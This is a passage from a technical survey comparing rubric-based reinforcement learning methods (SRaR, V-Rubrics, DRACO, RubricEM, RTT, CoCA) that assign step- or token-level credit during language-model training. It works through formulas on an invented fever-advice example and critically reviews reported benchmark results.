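| DAPO, final answer only | 67.3 | 72.3 |
| Rubric reward for the whole answer | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| SRaR | 72.5 | 75.8 |

The last two rows are a fair test of step-level rewards because both methods used the same rubrics and the same judge. With Qwen3-8B, SRaR also beat the whole-answer reward by 2.9 to 4.3 points when the rubric contained only suggestions, only pitfalls or only bonuses. In programming, it scored higher on all four benchmarks, but by at most 1.5 points.

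Normalising across answers was essential. Without it, accuracy fell to 56.8 per cent, because items that every answer satisfied still earned credit, and the policy learned to pack all its reasoning into one step. Keeping the outcome and rubric scores separate added little, since merging them before assigning them to steps still gave 72.1 per cent.

SRaR's lead over the whole-answer reward was larger on benchmarks with longer solutions for Qwen3-8B, but not for Qwen3-32B. With the larger model, the lead was 6.6 points on Minerva, which has the shortest solutions, and 0.8 on AIME 2025, which has the longest. Xie and colleagues also report that 26.5 per cent of answers on AIME 2025 looped repetitively under SRaR, compared with 48.1 per cent under the whole-answer reward. The untrained model looped in 56.8 per cent of answers, so the whole-answer reward did not introduce the problem. The average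 number of self-correction phrases per answer rose from 0.9 before training to 25.4 under the whole-answer reward and 14.8 under SRaR.

### V-Rubrics: credit up to the evidence

*V-Rubrics* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a model that answers questions about images. Its criteria check whether an answer describes the image correctly, reasons consistently and follows the instructions. For each criterion, the judge returns a verdict and, where it can, quotes the sentence in the answer that supports the verdict. A program finds this sentence and applies the criterion's advantage to every token from the beginning of the answer to the end of the sentence. If the program finds no match, it applies the advantage to the whole answer.

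The advantage of token $t$ in answer $i$ is

$$A_{i,t}=\alpha\,z(R_i^{\text{ans}})+(1-\alpha)\sum_j \rho_j\,z(s_{i,j})\,M_{i,j,t}$$

where $R_i^{\text{ans}}$ is 1 if the final answer is correct, $s_{i,j}$ is the verdict on criterion $j$, and $z$ normalises a score within the group. The weights $\rho_j$ add up to 1. The mask $M_{i,j,t}$ is 1 up to the end of the supporting sentence and 0 afterwards. Tian and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.5, so the final answer and the rubric count equally.

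The rubrics also contain pitfalls, such as a common misreading of a chart. If the judge confirms that an answer contains one, a veto cancels the answer's credit for the final answer and for all the positive criteria. A pitfall has no mask of its own, and the paper doesn't specify whether the cancellation comes before or after normalisation. If it came after and only removed the positive terms, the answer would lose its reward but receive no penalty. The following calculation assumes that the program sets the scores to zero before normalisation.

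In the three-step fever group, let V be the pitfall and C1 the only positive criterion, and suppose a judge accepts the final advice in A, C and D as correct. The veto sets both of C's scores to zero, so on each measure A and D score 1 while B and C score 0. Tian and colleagues use slightly different standard deviations for the two parts, which makes C's normalised scores −0.87 for the final answer and −1 for C1. C's supporting sentence for C1 is in step 2, so its tokens receive:

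| Part of the advantage in answer C | Step 1: temperature | Step 2: urgent care | Step 3: medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | −0.43 | −0.43 | −0.43 |
| C1 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Total | −0.93 | −0.93 | −0.43 |

The step with the unsafe medicine gets less than half the penalty of the harmless step and the good one before it. With any number of criteria, the penalty on a token can only stay the same or shrink as the answer goes on, because cancelled credit for the final answer penalises every token, while cancelled credit for each criterion penalises only the tokens up to that criterion's evidence. The violation therefore never gets a larger penalty than the text before it. To make the veto target the violation, a designer could also ask the judge to quote the offending sentence and add a penalty there.

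Tian and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 50,248 examples, using rubrics written by Gemini-3-Pro and groups of 12 answers. They compared three rewards, starting each run from the same fine-tuned model. The scores are averages over one general benchmark and three tests of academic knowledge.

| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 64.9 |
| Final answer only | 66.3 |
| Final answer and rubric, same advantage for every token | 67.7 |
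| Final answer and rubric, credit up to the evidence | 68.0 |

The rubric accounts for most of the improvement over the answer-only reward. The last change added only 0.3 points, and it combined localised credit with separate normalisation of each criterion. On seven tests of visual mathematics, charts and logic, the full method scored 62.5, compared with 61.9 for the answer-only reward, but the two runs used different batch sizes. These results are therefore very weak evidence for localised credit, and they don't test the veto separately.

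### DRACO: moving credit between an agent's steps

An agent that uses software tools may take dozens of steps to finish a task, and for many tasks no program can check whether it succeeded. *DRACO* (Gandhi, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) writes new criteria for each such task during training. A judge proposes criteria from the instructions, then reads each of the policy's attempts and adds criteria for the subgoals and mistakes it finds. It merges these into a single rubric, scores every attempt on it and names the steps responsible for each verdict. The reward for an attempt with $p$ passes and $f$ failures is $(p-f)/(p+f)$, which leaves out criteria that don't apply.

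The program removes criteria that no attempt failed, but keeps those that every attempt failed. The latter don't separate the attempts either, but they can affect how credit is divided within each one. If all the attempts make the same mistake, the step responsible gets less credit in the better attempts and more blame in the worse ones. Training can therefore discourage a mistake that the whole group makes, as long as the attempts differ in some other respect.

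To calculate this credit, the program starts with the ordinary GRPO advantage $A_i$ of the whole attempt. The quality $Q_k$ of step $k$ is the share of passes among the verdicts that cite it. A step that no verdict cites gets the average quality of the cited steps. The advantage for each token in step $k$ is then

$$a_k=A_i\,\frac{N\,w_k}{n_k\sum_\ell w_\ell},\qquad w_k=\begin{cases}Q_k & \text{if } A_i\ge 0\\ 1-Q_k & \text{if } A_i<0\end{cases}$$

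where $n_k$ is the number of tokens in the step and $N$ the number in all the steps. In a good attempt most of the credit goes to good steps, and in a bad one most of the blame goes to bad steps. The total over all tokens stays at $A_iN$.

In the three-step example, answer C meets one criterion and fails the other, so its advantage is −1. Step 2 has quality 1, step 3 has quality 0, and step 1, which no verdict cites, gets the average of 0.5. The advantages of steps 1, 2 and 3 are −1, 0 and −2. The urgent-care step is not penalized, but DRACO, unlike SRaR, never reinforces a good step in a below-average answer. This limits the harm if the judge wrongly praises a step, but it also means that good steps in weak answers go unrewarded.

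Two steps of equal quality have the same total influence regardless of length, so each token in the shorter step gets a larger advantage. In an attempt with 15 equally good steps and 3,000 tokens, each token of a 20-token step gets ten times the original advantage. The rule removes any incentive to pad good steps, but it also increases the harm from wrongly citing a short step.

Gandhi and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 90 tasks from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, with GPT-5.4 as the judge and groups of six. They tested it on a normal set of AppWorld tasks, a challenge set with unfamiliar apps, and customer-service tasks from τ-bench, which they had not used in training. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

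| Training | AppWorld, normal | AppWorld, challenge | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.4 | 49.7 | 15.8 |
| Reward from unit tests | 80.0 | 59.9 | 17.6 |
| Fixed rubric | 81.1 | 60.5 | 19.4 |
| Fixed rubric, step credit | 81.9 | 59.4 | 18.7 |
| Generated rubrics | 82.1 | 59.3 | 19.7 |
| Generated rubrics, step credit (DRACO) | 85.3 | 61.5 | 20.4 |

Step credit improved results by 0.7 to 3.2 points with the generated rubrics, but with the fixed rubric it helped on one test and hurt on two. Gandhi and colleagues explain that criteria written for all tasks at once are too general to point to particular steps. The fixed rubric also soon stopped separating attempts, with pass rates in the mid-90s after about 25 training steps.

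On the challenge set, however, DRACO's lead over the plain fixed rubric was only one point. When a task counted only if the agent completed it in all three tries, the fixed rubric did better on that set, at 45.6 per cent against DRACO's 43.9. The repeated tests used the same trained models, so they don't measure how much results vary between training runs. Combining generated rubrics with step credit looks promising, but most of the gain over the untrained model came from using rubric rewards of any kind.

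### RubricEM: a rubric for each phase of a task

*RubricEM* (Li, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that search for information and write long reports. For every question, the agent goes through four phases, which it marks as plan, research, review and answer. Unlike the training phases in Rubicon, these are phases of a single task.

During the planning phase, the agent writes a rubric to guide its work. A separate judge compares several attempts at the same question and writes a scoring rubric for each phase. The judge doesn't score an attempt against the agent's own rubric, so the agent can't raise its score just by writing an easier one.

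A plan may look sensible and still lead to a poor report. To take later results into account, RubricEM calculates a return for each phase:

$$G_{i,k}=R_{i,k}+\sum_{j>k}\lambda_{k,j}R_{i,j}$$

Here $R_{i,k}$ is the judge's score for phase $k$ of attempt $i$, between 0 and 1, and $\lambda_{k,j}$ sets how much the score in the later phase $j$ adds to the return for phase $k$. For each phase, the program normalises these returns across the group and gives the result to every token the agent wrote in that phase. The update excludes the tools' output.

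Suppose a phase's return is its own score plus half the score of each later phase. One attempt gets 0.8 for its plan and 0.4 for each of the three later phases, so its plan has a return of 0.8 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.4. Another gets 0.5 for its plan and 0.7 for each later phase, so its plan has a return of 1.55. If these are the only two attempts, training favours the second plan, although the judge gave the first a higher score. But the returns don't show whether the second plan led to the better report or the agent was just luckier with its searches.

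The other methods handle delayed effects differently. V-Rubrics assigns credit or blame to everything before the evidence, so the beginning of an answer receives some from nearly every criterion. In DRACO, the judge can name several steps for one verdict, including an early mistake that caused a later failure. SRaR allows only one step per item, so only its outcome term can credit an early step for making a later one possible.

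Li and colleagues first taught Qwen3-8B the four phases with examples from Gemini 3.1 Pro, then trained it with reinforcement learning. Its average score on four research benchmarks rose from 49.2 to 55.5, compared with 53.6 for DR Tulu, an earlier model of the same size. RubricEM also trains the model to write reflections on its finished attempts, which it can use on later questions, so the comparison with DR Tulu doesn't isolate the effect of assigning credit by phase.

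A smaller experiment does separate the reflections from the phase rewards. Li and colleagues trained four versions from the same starting model for 600 steps and tested each on 100 questions per benchmark. Phase rewards and reflection training each improved the average over rewarding only the final report, and using both was best. But the phase-reward version both added rubrics for the earlier phases and passed later scores back to them. A version with $\lambda_{k,j}=0$ for all later phases would show whether passing the scores back helps.

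### When the judge names the wrong step

A correct verdict can still do harm if the judge assigns it to the wrong step or passage. Suppose each criterion is worth one point, and SRaR's judge detects the medicine in answer C but assigns the violation to step 2. Step 2 then scores 1 − 1 = 0, and its advantage falls from 0.58 to −1, while the step containing the medicine gets an advantage of zero. Training would discourage the advice to seek urgent care but not the medicine.

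Xie and colleagues compared their judge's verdicts and chosen steps with those of two of the paper's authors on 664 rubric items. The judge and the authors agreed on 89.3 per cent of verdicts. When both named a step, they named the same one in 80.7 per cent of cases. When the judge graded the same solution again, its choices agreed 99.7 per cent of the time, so its errors are mostly consistent.

SRaR seems to tolerate a fair number of these errors. Its average accuracy was 70.9 per cent with Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge and 71.0 with the much smaller Qwen3-4B, compared with 69.0 for the whole-answer reward. The smaller judge did no worse than the larger one, which also suggests that differences of about a point may be noise.

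SRaR compares steps by number, which causes a related problem even when the judge is right. If answer D recommended urgent care in step 1 instead of step 2, no other answer would have an item tied to step 1, so the formula would have nothing to compare D's step with and would give it no credit. RubricEM avoids this by comparing phases with the same purpose.

Better results alone can't confirm that credit reaches the right steps, because, as Gandhi and colleagues point out, a policy may improve even when a method credits the wrong steps and may fail to improve when it credits the right ones. A direct test would be to shuffle the judge's citations among the steps and train again, much as Lv and colleagues did with the arrows in their prerequisite graphs. If performance stayed the same, the locations of the citations would not explain the improvement.

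### Criteria about the whole answer

Whether an answer is concise, consistent in tone or free of contradictions depends on more than one step. If an answer is too long because five short paragraphs repeat each other, a judge that has to pick one step may wrongly pick the longest paragraph. Criteria about the whole answer belong in a reward term that applies to every token. V-Rubrics does this by default when it finds no supporting sentence. SRaR's judge can mark an item as concerning the whole solution, though the paper doesn't explain how that affects the reward.

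A contradiction is easier to locate because it involves at least two passages, and DRACO's judge can cite them. But only one of them may be wrong, and penalising a correct passage teaches the policy to avoid a true statement. A judge with a reference answer could check which passage is wrong.

### Missing content has no location

Answer B never recommends urgent care, so there is no sentence to penalise. The method's designer must still choose how to handle the failed verdict, and the options have different effects.

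The simplest option is to penalize the whole answer. V-Rubrics would assign −0.93 to every token in B, including the harmless passages about temperature and comfort. This is crude but defensible for a critical omission, which makes the whole answer inadequate for the parent. It makes less sense when the omission is minor.

The judge could instead penalize the step where the missing content should have been. In B that is step 2, which deals with what to do now. SRaR gives it −1.73, as in the first table, and DRACO gives the three steps −1, −2 and 0. This discourages whatever B wrote there instead of advising urgent care, even if the text is good advice, such as writing down the baby's temperature every hour. RubricEM's phases make it easier to choose the step. If a report lacks evidence on a side effect, the judge can lower the score for the research phase, where the agent should have looked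 for it. The penalty still falls on every search in that phase, including the good ones.

A judge might also decline to name a step. SRaR gives its judge a code for this but, again, doesn't state how it affects the reward. If the program ignored the item, B would drop out of the comparison for step 2. The remaining answers, A, C and D, all recommend urgent care, so their scores would be equal and their advantages zero. The policy would then learn nothing about urgent care from this group, even though B dangerously omits it. DRACO's formula also fails if the only verdict with a citation is B's pass on medicines. Every step then gets quality 1 and the weights for distributing blame are all zero, so the formula divides zero by zero. The program needs a rule for such cases, and spreading the penalty evenly would be reasonable.

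A designer could also keep B in the comparison with a score of zero but apply the result only to passages that exist. The urgent-care steps in A, C and D would each get 0.58, and B would get no local penalty. Because next-token probabilities add up to 1, making that advice more likely also makes the alternatives less likely at the same point in similar answers. This teaches the policy what to write without penalizing unrelated text, but it works only if at least one answer in the group contains the missing content.

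## Training a model to find the relevant tokens

A judge can name a step or quote a sentence, but its verdict may depend on an even shorter piece of text. If an instruction bans the word "ride", using that word once breaks the instruction. In *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026), Xu, Zheng and colleagues train a separate model, called a discriminator, to estimate how relevant each token is to each criterion. Their method, RTT, then concentrates credit or blame on the relevant tokens. They built it for instruction following, where the criteria are constraints in the user's request, such as a word limit or a required phrase.

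### Making and labelling violations

The discriminator needs training examples of both violated and satisfied constraints. The researchers began with 22,656 examples from Tulu-3, a public fine-tuning dataset, and 16,969 instructions from another dataset, HiR-16K, which they paired with answers from Gemini-3-Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Strong models probably follow most instructions, so the researchers produced violations in two ways.

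The first is a minimal edit, in which GPT-5.2 receives an answer and one of its constraints and changes as little as possible to break that constraint. In the fever example, it might add a sentence that recommends an unsafe medicine. The second is to withhold a constraint, so that Qwen3-4B-Instruct answers the question without seeing it. Withholding doesn't guarantee a violation, since an answer may recommend urgent care anyway. Minimal edits give a cleaner contrast because the two versions differ in little except the words that break the constraint. The finished dataset has 62,714 examples.

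A language model then labels the relevant text. It decides whether the constraint concerns the whole answer or only part of it and, if only part, whether it requires or forbids something. The labels follow from this:

| Constraint | Relevant tokens if met | Relevant tokens if violated |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns the whole answer, such as a word limit | all | all |
| Requires something, such as a phrase | the text that supplies it | none |
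| Forbids something, such as a word | none | the offending text |

The labelling model quotes the relevant text exactly, and a program marks the matching tokens 1 and the rest 0. The discriminator, initially Qwen3-4B-Base or Llama-3.2-3B-Base, learns to predict these marks. Its prompt contains the constraint and the answer, but not the question or the judge's verdict. It gives each token a relevance score between 0 and 1.

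### From relevance to advantages

During training, a judge or a program decides whether answer $i$ meets constraint $k$. The score $s_{i,k}$ is 1 if it does and −1 if it doesn't. With $p_{i,k,t}$ as the relevance of token $t$, the token's reward is

$$r_{i,k,t}=s_{i,k}\,p_{i,k,t}$$

RTT normalises these rewards over the tokens of the one answer, averages the results over the $K$ constraints, and adds half of that average to the ordinary GRPO advantage $A_i$:

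$$\hat A_{i,t}=A_i+\frac12\cdot\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{r_{i,k,t}-\operatorname{mean}_t(r_{i,k,t})}{\operatorname{std}_t(r_{i,k,t})}$$

Suppose an answer violates its only constraint, and its four tokens have relevance 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 to that constraint. The token rewards are −0.9, −0.1, −0.1 and −0.1, with mean −0.3 and standard deviation 0.346. The table shows the normalised rewards, and the totals if the whole answer has an advantage of −1 for violating the constraint or 1 for meeting it.

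| | Relevant token | Each other token |
|---|---|---|
| Violated: token-level advantage | −1.73 | 0.58 |
| Violated: total | −1.87 | −0.71 |
| Met: token-level advantage | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| Met: total | 1.87 | 0.71 |

The token-level term pushes up the three irrelevant tokens when the answer violates the constraint and pushes them down when the answer meets it. This happens because centring subtracts the answer's mean, which makes the token-level advantages add up to zero. The term can therefore only redistribute credit within an answer, and the GRPO advantage has to reflect whether the answer was good. In the table, the GRPO advantage is large enough to give all four totals the correct sign.

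### What centring does to longer answers

Suppose V counts as an ordinary constraint in the fever group, alongside C1 to C4, and all five have equal weight. Answer C then meets four of the five, and its GRPO advantage is 0.90. Suppose also that C consists of five equally long passages, one for each constraint, and that the discriminator is perfect. The medicine passage gets −2 from V, which it violates, and −0.5 from each of the other four constraints, to which it is irrelevant, for an average of −0.8. Each good passage averages 0.2. Halving these averages and adding them to the GRPO advantage gives a total of 1.00 for each good passage and 0.50 for the medicine passage. Training therefore still encourages the unsafe recommendation, though only half as strongly as the rest of the answer.

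RTT gives a better result here with an all-or-nothing reward. That reward alone leaves every GRPO advantage in this group at zero, but with RTT the good passages in C get 0.1 and the medicine gets −0.4. The token-level term can therefore provide a signal in groups where an all-or-nothing reward provides none.

RTT also provides a training signal for saturated criteria. Because it compares parts of a single answer with each other, it keeps raising the probability of the text that fulfils these criteria and lowering the probability of the text around it.

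The share of relevant text also matters. If a violation covers 90% of an answer, the other 10% has a token-level advantage of 3. Half of that is 1.5, which outweighs a GRPO advantage of −1, so training makes this text more likely even though it is part of a bad answer.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes the discriminator's confidence from the calculation, so relevance scores of 0.13, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10 produce the same advantages as 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. This is a risk in four of the six cases in the labelling table, where every token should have the same relevance. The term is zero, as it should be, when the scores are exactly equal, but a trained network will rarely return such scores, and normalisation scales small differences up to the same spread as large ones.

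Missing content is one of these cases. In one of the paper's examples, an answer had to begin with "My Answer:" but began with "Answer:". Relevance fell to almost nothing throughout, so nothing directed the token-level term to the opening, where the mistake was. In another example, an answer had to attribute recent warming mainly to human emissions but blamed the sun. The labelling rule would mark no token as relevant, since the required statement is absent, yet the discriminator highlighted the false claim. This is more useful than marking nothing, but a designer can't rely on the discriminator to do it.

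Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *CoCA*, avoid the changes of sign by multiplying each criterion's advantage by positive token weights that average one.

### Why not normalise across answers?

The obvious alternative is to pool the tokens of all answers in the group and normalise each constraint over the pool. Long answers then dominate, because the pooled mean is

$$\mu_k=\sum_i \frac{T_i}{N}\,\bar r_{i,k}$$

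where $T_i$ is the length of answer $i$, $N$ the total length of the group and $\bar r_{i,k}$ the answer's mean token reward. The standard deviation depends on length in the same way.

Suppose a group has a 900-token answer and a 100-token answer, and the constraint concerns the whole answer, so all relevance scores are 1. If the long answer meets the constraint and the short one doesn't, the pooled mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.6. Each token gets 0.33 in the long answer and −3 in the short one. If the two answers were equally long, their tokens would get 1 and −1.

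The researchers say that pooling suppresses the signal from short answers. Their derivation shows only that long answers set the mean and standard deviation, and in this example the short answer's signal grows. Either way, pooling makes the strength of an update depend on the length of the other answers. Normalising within one answer removes that dependence but also removes the comparison between answers. In the example, it would make both token-level terms zero.

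### Results in instruction following

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B for 500 steps with eight answers per prompt. They compared two whole-answer rewards, the share of constraints met and an all-or-nothing score, each with and without RTT's token-level term. The table shows average scores on four benchmarks (IFEval, IFBench, MulDimIF and AdvancedIF), where an answer counts only if it meets every constraint.

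| Policy | Untrained | Share met | Share met, RTT | All-or-nothing | All-or-nothing, RTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 53.7 | 59.3 | 60.9 | 59.4 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 44.0 | 51.1 | 54.2 | 53.3 | 54.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.3 | 46.3 | 51.0 | 50.6 | 53.1 |

Across the two kinds of reward, RTT raised accuracy by an average of 2.50 percentage points on this strict measure and 1.64 points on the share of individual constraints met. Nearly a third of the strict gain comes from Llama with the share-based reward, where ordinary training became unstable and accuracy dropped sharply. RTT stayed stable there, which may be a benefit in itself, but simply switching to the all-or-nothing reward recovered almost as much accuracy. RTT's best version beat the better whole-answer reward for each policy by 1.4 to 2.4 points.

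To check whether reinforcement learning was needed, the researchers also fine-tuned the policies on Gemini-3-Pro's answers, and separately on preferences for those answers over Qwen2.5-7B's. Neither method changed any score by more than three points, whereas reinforcement learning, even without RTT, raised Qwen3-4B's score on MulDimIF by 18 points.

The published results don't show how much scores varied between training runs. RTT beat its counterpart on every benchmark with every policy and both rewards, but these 24 wins come from only six pairs of runs. If RTT made no difference, six wins out of six would happen by chance one time in 64, so the direction of the effect is fairly credible, but its size is less certain. Every strict IFBench score is a multiple of 1/294, which suggests that the test has 294 prompts. If so, Qwen3-4B's gain of 1.7 points with the all-or-nothing reward amounts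 to five prompts. The researchers say they averaged five completions per prompt, but such averages would rarely all come out as whole numbers of prompts.

The method of normalisation mattered as much as the discriminator. With the all-or-nothing reward and pooled normalisation, the three policies averaged 58.4, 53.0 and 51.9. The two Qwen models scored slightly lower than they did without a token-level term.

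### Does the discriminator find the right tokens?

To test whether it matters which tokens get credit, the researchers replaced the discriminator's scores with random numbers between 0 and 1. They also tried uniform weights, which make the token-level term vanish, and a discriminator trained on naive labels. To produce these labels, the labelling model extracted the text most closely related to the constraint, without first checking whether the constraint applied to the whole answer or forbade something. All four runs used Qwen3-4B and the all-or-nothing reward.

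| Token weights | IFEval | IFBench | MulDimIF | AdvancedIF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 70.4 | 33.0 | 61.8 | 46.5 | 52.9 |
| Uniform | 83.0 | 33.0 | 74.3 | 47.3 | 59.4 |
| Naive labels | 85.0 | 31.0 | 75.1 | 46.2 | 59.3 |
| Full labelling scheme | 85.2 | 34.7 | 76.8 | 47.5 | 61.0 |

Random weights left the policy slightly worse than it was before training. This is good evidence that it matters which tokens get the weight, and it suggests that a bad discriminator can be worse than none. But random weights are a harsher test than shuffling whole passages would be, because they also break up every phrase and add noise where the term should have no effect.

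The comparison with naive labels is more informative. The discriminator trained on those labels learned to pick out related text but gave no overall improvement over uniform weights. The full scheme, which also teaches the discriminator when to mark everything or nothing, scored 1.7 points higher than naive labels, with one run per version. A plausible explanation is that it adds less noise when everything or nothing should be marked.

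The weight of one half on the token-level term also comes from an experiment with Qwen3-4B, in which the researchers tried weights of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 while keeping the GRPO advantage at full strength. Every positive weight did about as well as zero or better, and performance peaked at 0.5. They attribute the decline above 0.5 to the centring, because a larger weight makes differences within an answer outweigh the comparison between answers. They chose the weight using three of the benchmarks on which they report results, so those results may slightly overstate how well the method works.

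RTT's discriminator adds little compute to training. Training Qwen3-4B took 1,511 GPU hours, including 118 for the discriminator, which added 8.5 per cent to the time the same training would take without it. Generating the answers took over three quarters of the time. These figures exclude making and labelling the 62,714 examples and training the discriminator, which a developer would have to repeat for a new domain if the discriminator didn't transfer.

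### A later comparison

*AnchorCredit* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested RTT on a different kind of task, in which the model states values that have known answers, so no judge is involved. In one task, the model reasons about a product from its picture and description, then states its packaged weight, its dimensions and whether it can be folded. In a second, it estimates the fat, carbohydrates and protein in a photographed dish. The paper's own method uses the policy's attention, the internal weights that govern how much each token draws on earlier ones, to measure how strongly a stated value draws on each sentence of the reasoning. It then gives each sentence the advantage of the value it seems to support.

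The policy was Qwen3.5-4B. For foldability, a higher score is better; the other figures are relative errors in per cent, where lower is better.

| Target | GRPO | RTT | AnchorCredit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packaged weight | 30.9 | 29.9 | 25.1 |
| Dimensions | 22.5 | 23.5 | 19.7 |
| Foldability | 89.6 | 90.9 | 91.3 |
| Fat | 40.1 | 42.3 | 37.1 |
| Carbohydrates | 32.4 | 32.6 | 31.5 |
| Protein | 32.6 | 37.4 | 30.6 |

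RTT beat GRPO on two targets and did worse on four. The comparison comes from people promoting a rival method, who had more reason to tune their own, and each column reflects one training run per task. Results also vary widely between runs. When Li and colleagues trained GRPO three times, its weight error averaged 28.4, compared with 30.9 in the table and 29.9 for RTT. RTT's one-point advantage on weight therefore means little, but its nearly five-point deficit on protein is harder to dismiss.

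The same experiments give reason to doubt that credit needs to be assigned to individual tokens. When Li and colleagues assigned AnchorCredit's advantages token by token instead of sentence by sentence, the weight error rose from 25.1 to 27.0 and the dimension error from 19.7 to 20.4, while foldability hardly changed. Words in a line of reasoning depend on one another, so separating them may add more noise than precision. A banned word is different because it can break a constraint by itself.

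A trained discriminator may not be necessary either. *CoRT* rescores each answer with and without the rubric in the prompt and measures relevance by the change in the policy's own probabilities. Its abstract reports an average gain of 4.4 points over matched GRPO training and describes the results as "competitive" with learned token-level methods, but does not claim to beat them.

### From checkable constraints to open-ended quality

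The benchmarks used to test RTT suit it well, because many of their instructions can be checked almost mechanically and the text that shows whether an instruction was followed is often short. Of the four benchmarks, AdvancedIF, which has human-written rubrics, is probably the closest to open-ended work. RTT's average gain there was 1.6 points, compared with 3.0 on IFEval and 3.5 on MulDimIF. This may mean that RTT helps less with open-ended work, but the evidence is only suggestive, since the gain on IFBench was also small, at 1.9 points.

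The researchers also tested the policies trained with RTT and the all-or-nothing reward on mathematics and general knowledge. Qwen3-4B's score rose from 87.2 to 91.8 on MATH-500 and fell from 69.6 to 66.8 on MMLU-Pro. Llama gained 3.4 points on MATH-500, and the other changes were a point or less. Training on instructions therefore did little damage to performance on these tests. The results don't isolate the effect of token-level credit, because every trained policy in the table used it. Multiple-choice questions also don't measure the quality of a long answer.

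RTT may help less on open-ended tasks, where criteria such as a reassuring tone or a sensible order of priorities concern the whole answer and many serious faults are omissions. In both cases, a perfect discriminator would give every token the same score, so the token-level term would contribute nothing. Shan and Shao note that denser rewards can speed up learning but may miss overall quality.

RTT could also worsen a known problem. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that an additive reward encourages medical answers that name checklist items without analysing them. If a criterion only requires an answer to mention warning signs, RTT gives the tokens that mention them more credit than the explanation around them. A wrong verdict would also do more harm, because it reverses the sign of the token-level term where that term is strongest. If the judge mistakes the violation in the four-token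 example for compliance, the offending token's token-level advantage changes from −1.73 to 1.73.

The researchers name scientific and creative writing as areas for future work. They also say it is still an open challenge to build a discriminator that transfers between kinds of task without new labels. A fair test would be to train a model with RTT on rubrics like HealthBench's and grade its answers on criteria not used in training.

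## Reading token credit from the model's own probabilities

A policy can usually follow a criterion when the prompt includes it, so it already has some information about which words bear on that criterion. Several methods use this information instead of a separately trained relevance model like the one in *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026). The policy answers the prompt as usual. The training program then runs the answer through the policy with and without the criterion in the prompt, and compares the probabilities at each token. The tokens where the probabilities change most count as the most relevant.

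Suppose answer B in the fever example contains the words "With this temperature, you should". The policy might give "wait" a probability of 0.8 as the next word and "go" 0.2. If the prompt also tells it to recommend urgent care, these probabilities might swap. Halfway through the word "thermometer", the next token is almost certain with or without that criterion in the prompt. The comparison is fast because the policy can process all the tokens of an existing answer in parallel, but must write a new answer one token at a time.

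### CoCA: a budget for each criterion

In CoCA, the method of Zhu and colleagues, the judge's verdicts determine how much credit or blame each criterion brings, and the probability shifts determine only where it goes. The budget of criterion $j$ in answer $i$ is

$$A_{i,j}=\frac{w_j\,(z_{i,j}-\bar z_j)}{\sum_{\ell:\,w_\ell>0}w_\ell}$$

where $\bar z_j$ is the share of the group's answers with a verdict of 1 and the other symbols are those of the weighted sum. An answer's budgets add up to its reward minus the group's mean, which is the advantage in Dr. GRPO.

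To measure the shift at a token, the program compares the policy's probabilities without the criterion, $P$, and with it, $Q$, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$d=\tfrac12\sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{M(a)}+\tfrac12\sum_a Q(a)\log\frac{Q(a)}{M(a)},\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

The sums run over every token $a$ that could come next. The divergence is 0 if the two sets of probabilities are identical and $\ln 2$, about 0.69, if they share no possible token. For the swap between "wait" and "go", it is 0.19. It measures the size of a change but not its direction, so it is the same whether the answer says "wait" or "go".

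The program turns the divergences into positive token weights that average 1, and multiplies each budget by its weights:

$$\omega_{i,j,t}=\frac{T_i\,e^{\beta d_{i,j,t}}}{\sum_u e^{\beta d_{i,j,u}}},\qquad \hat A_{i,t}=\sum_j A_{i,j}\,\omega_{i,j,t}$$

$T_i$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $\beta$ (not the KL strength of the same name) controls how concentrated the credit is. With $\beta=5$, used for medicine, a token can get at most 32 times the weight of another in the same answer. With $\beta=3$, used for science, the limit is 8 times. Because the weights average 1, the mean credit for each criterion equals its budget. To save computation, the program computes these weights only for the two criteria with the largest budgets in each answer, whether credit or blame, and spreads the other budgets evenly across the tokens.

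### A budget worked through

If the unsafe medicine in answer C has a weight of −3, as before, C gets a reward of 0.7 against a group mean of 0.6. Its advantage is therefore 0.1, so ordinary training would encourage every token in it, including those that name the medicine.

C's budget for the medicine is −3 × (1 − 0.25)/10 = −0.225, and its budget for urgent care is 5 × (1 − 0.75)/10 = 0.125. The budgets for the thermometer, warning signs and feeding are 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. CoCA spreads these three evenly because they are smaller. Suppose C has five equally long passages, one for each item, and the divergence for each criterion is 0.3 in the passage it concerns and 0 elsewhere. With $\beta=5$, the weights are 2.64 in that passage and 0.59 in each of the other four.

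| Passage in answer C | Medicine budget | Urgent-care budget | Other budgets | Token advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −0.59 | 0.07 | 0.20 | −0.32 |
| Urgent care | −0.13 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Each of the other three | −0.13 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Average over the answer | −0.225 | 0.125 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Training now discourages the medicine and encourages the rest of the answer, while the average advantage is still 0.1. But if the gap in divergence between the relevant passage and the others were below about 0.09 for both criteria, the medicine would still get a positive advantage.

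The method can also assign the penalty for missing content to specific tokens. Answer B's largest budget is −0.375, for omitting urgent care. This penalty should concentrate where the policy, with the criterion in its prompt, would have begun to recommend urgent care, such as after "you should". Training then discourages whatever B wrote there instead, but the penalty can cover far fewer tokens than one applied to a whole step.

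### What CoCA changed in training

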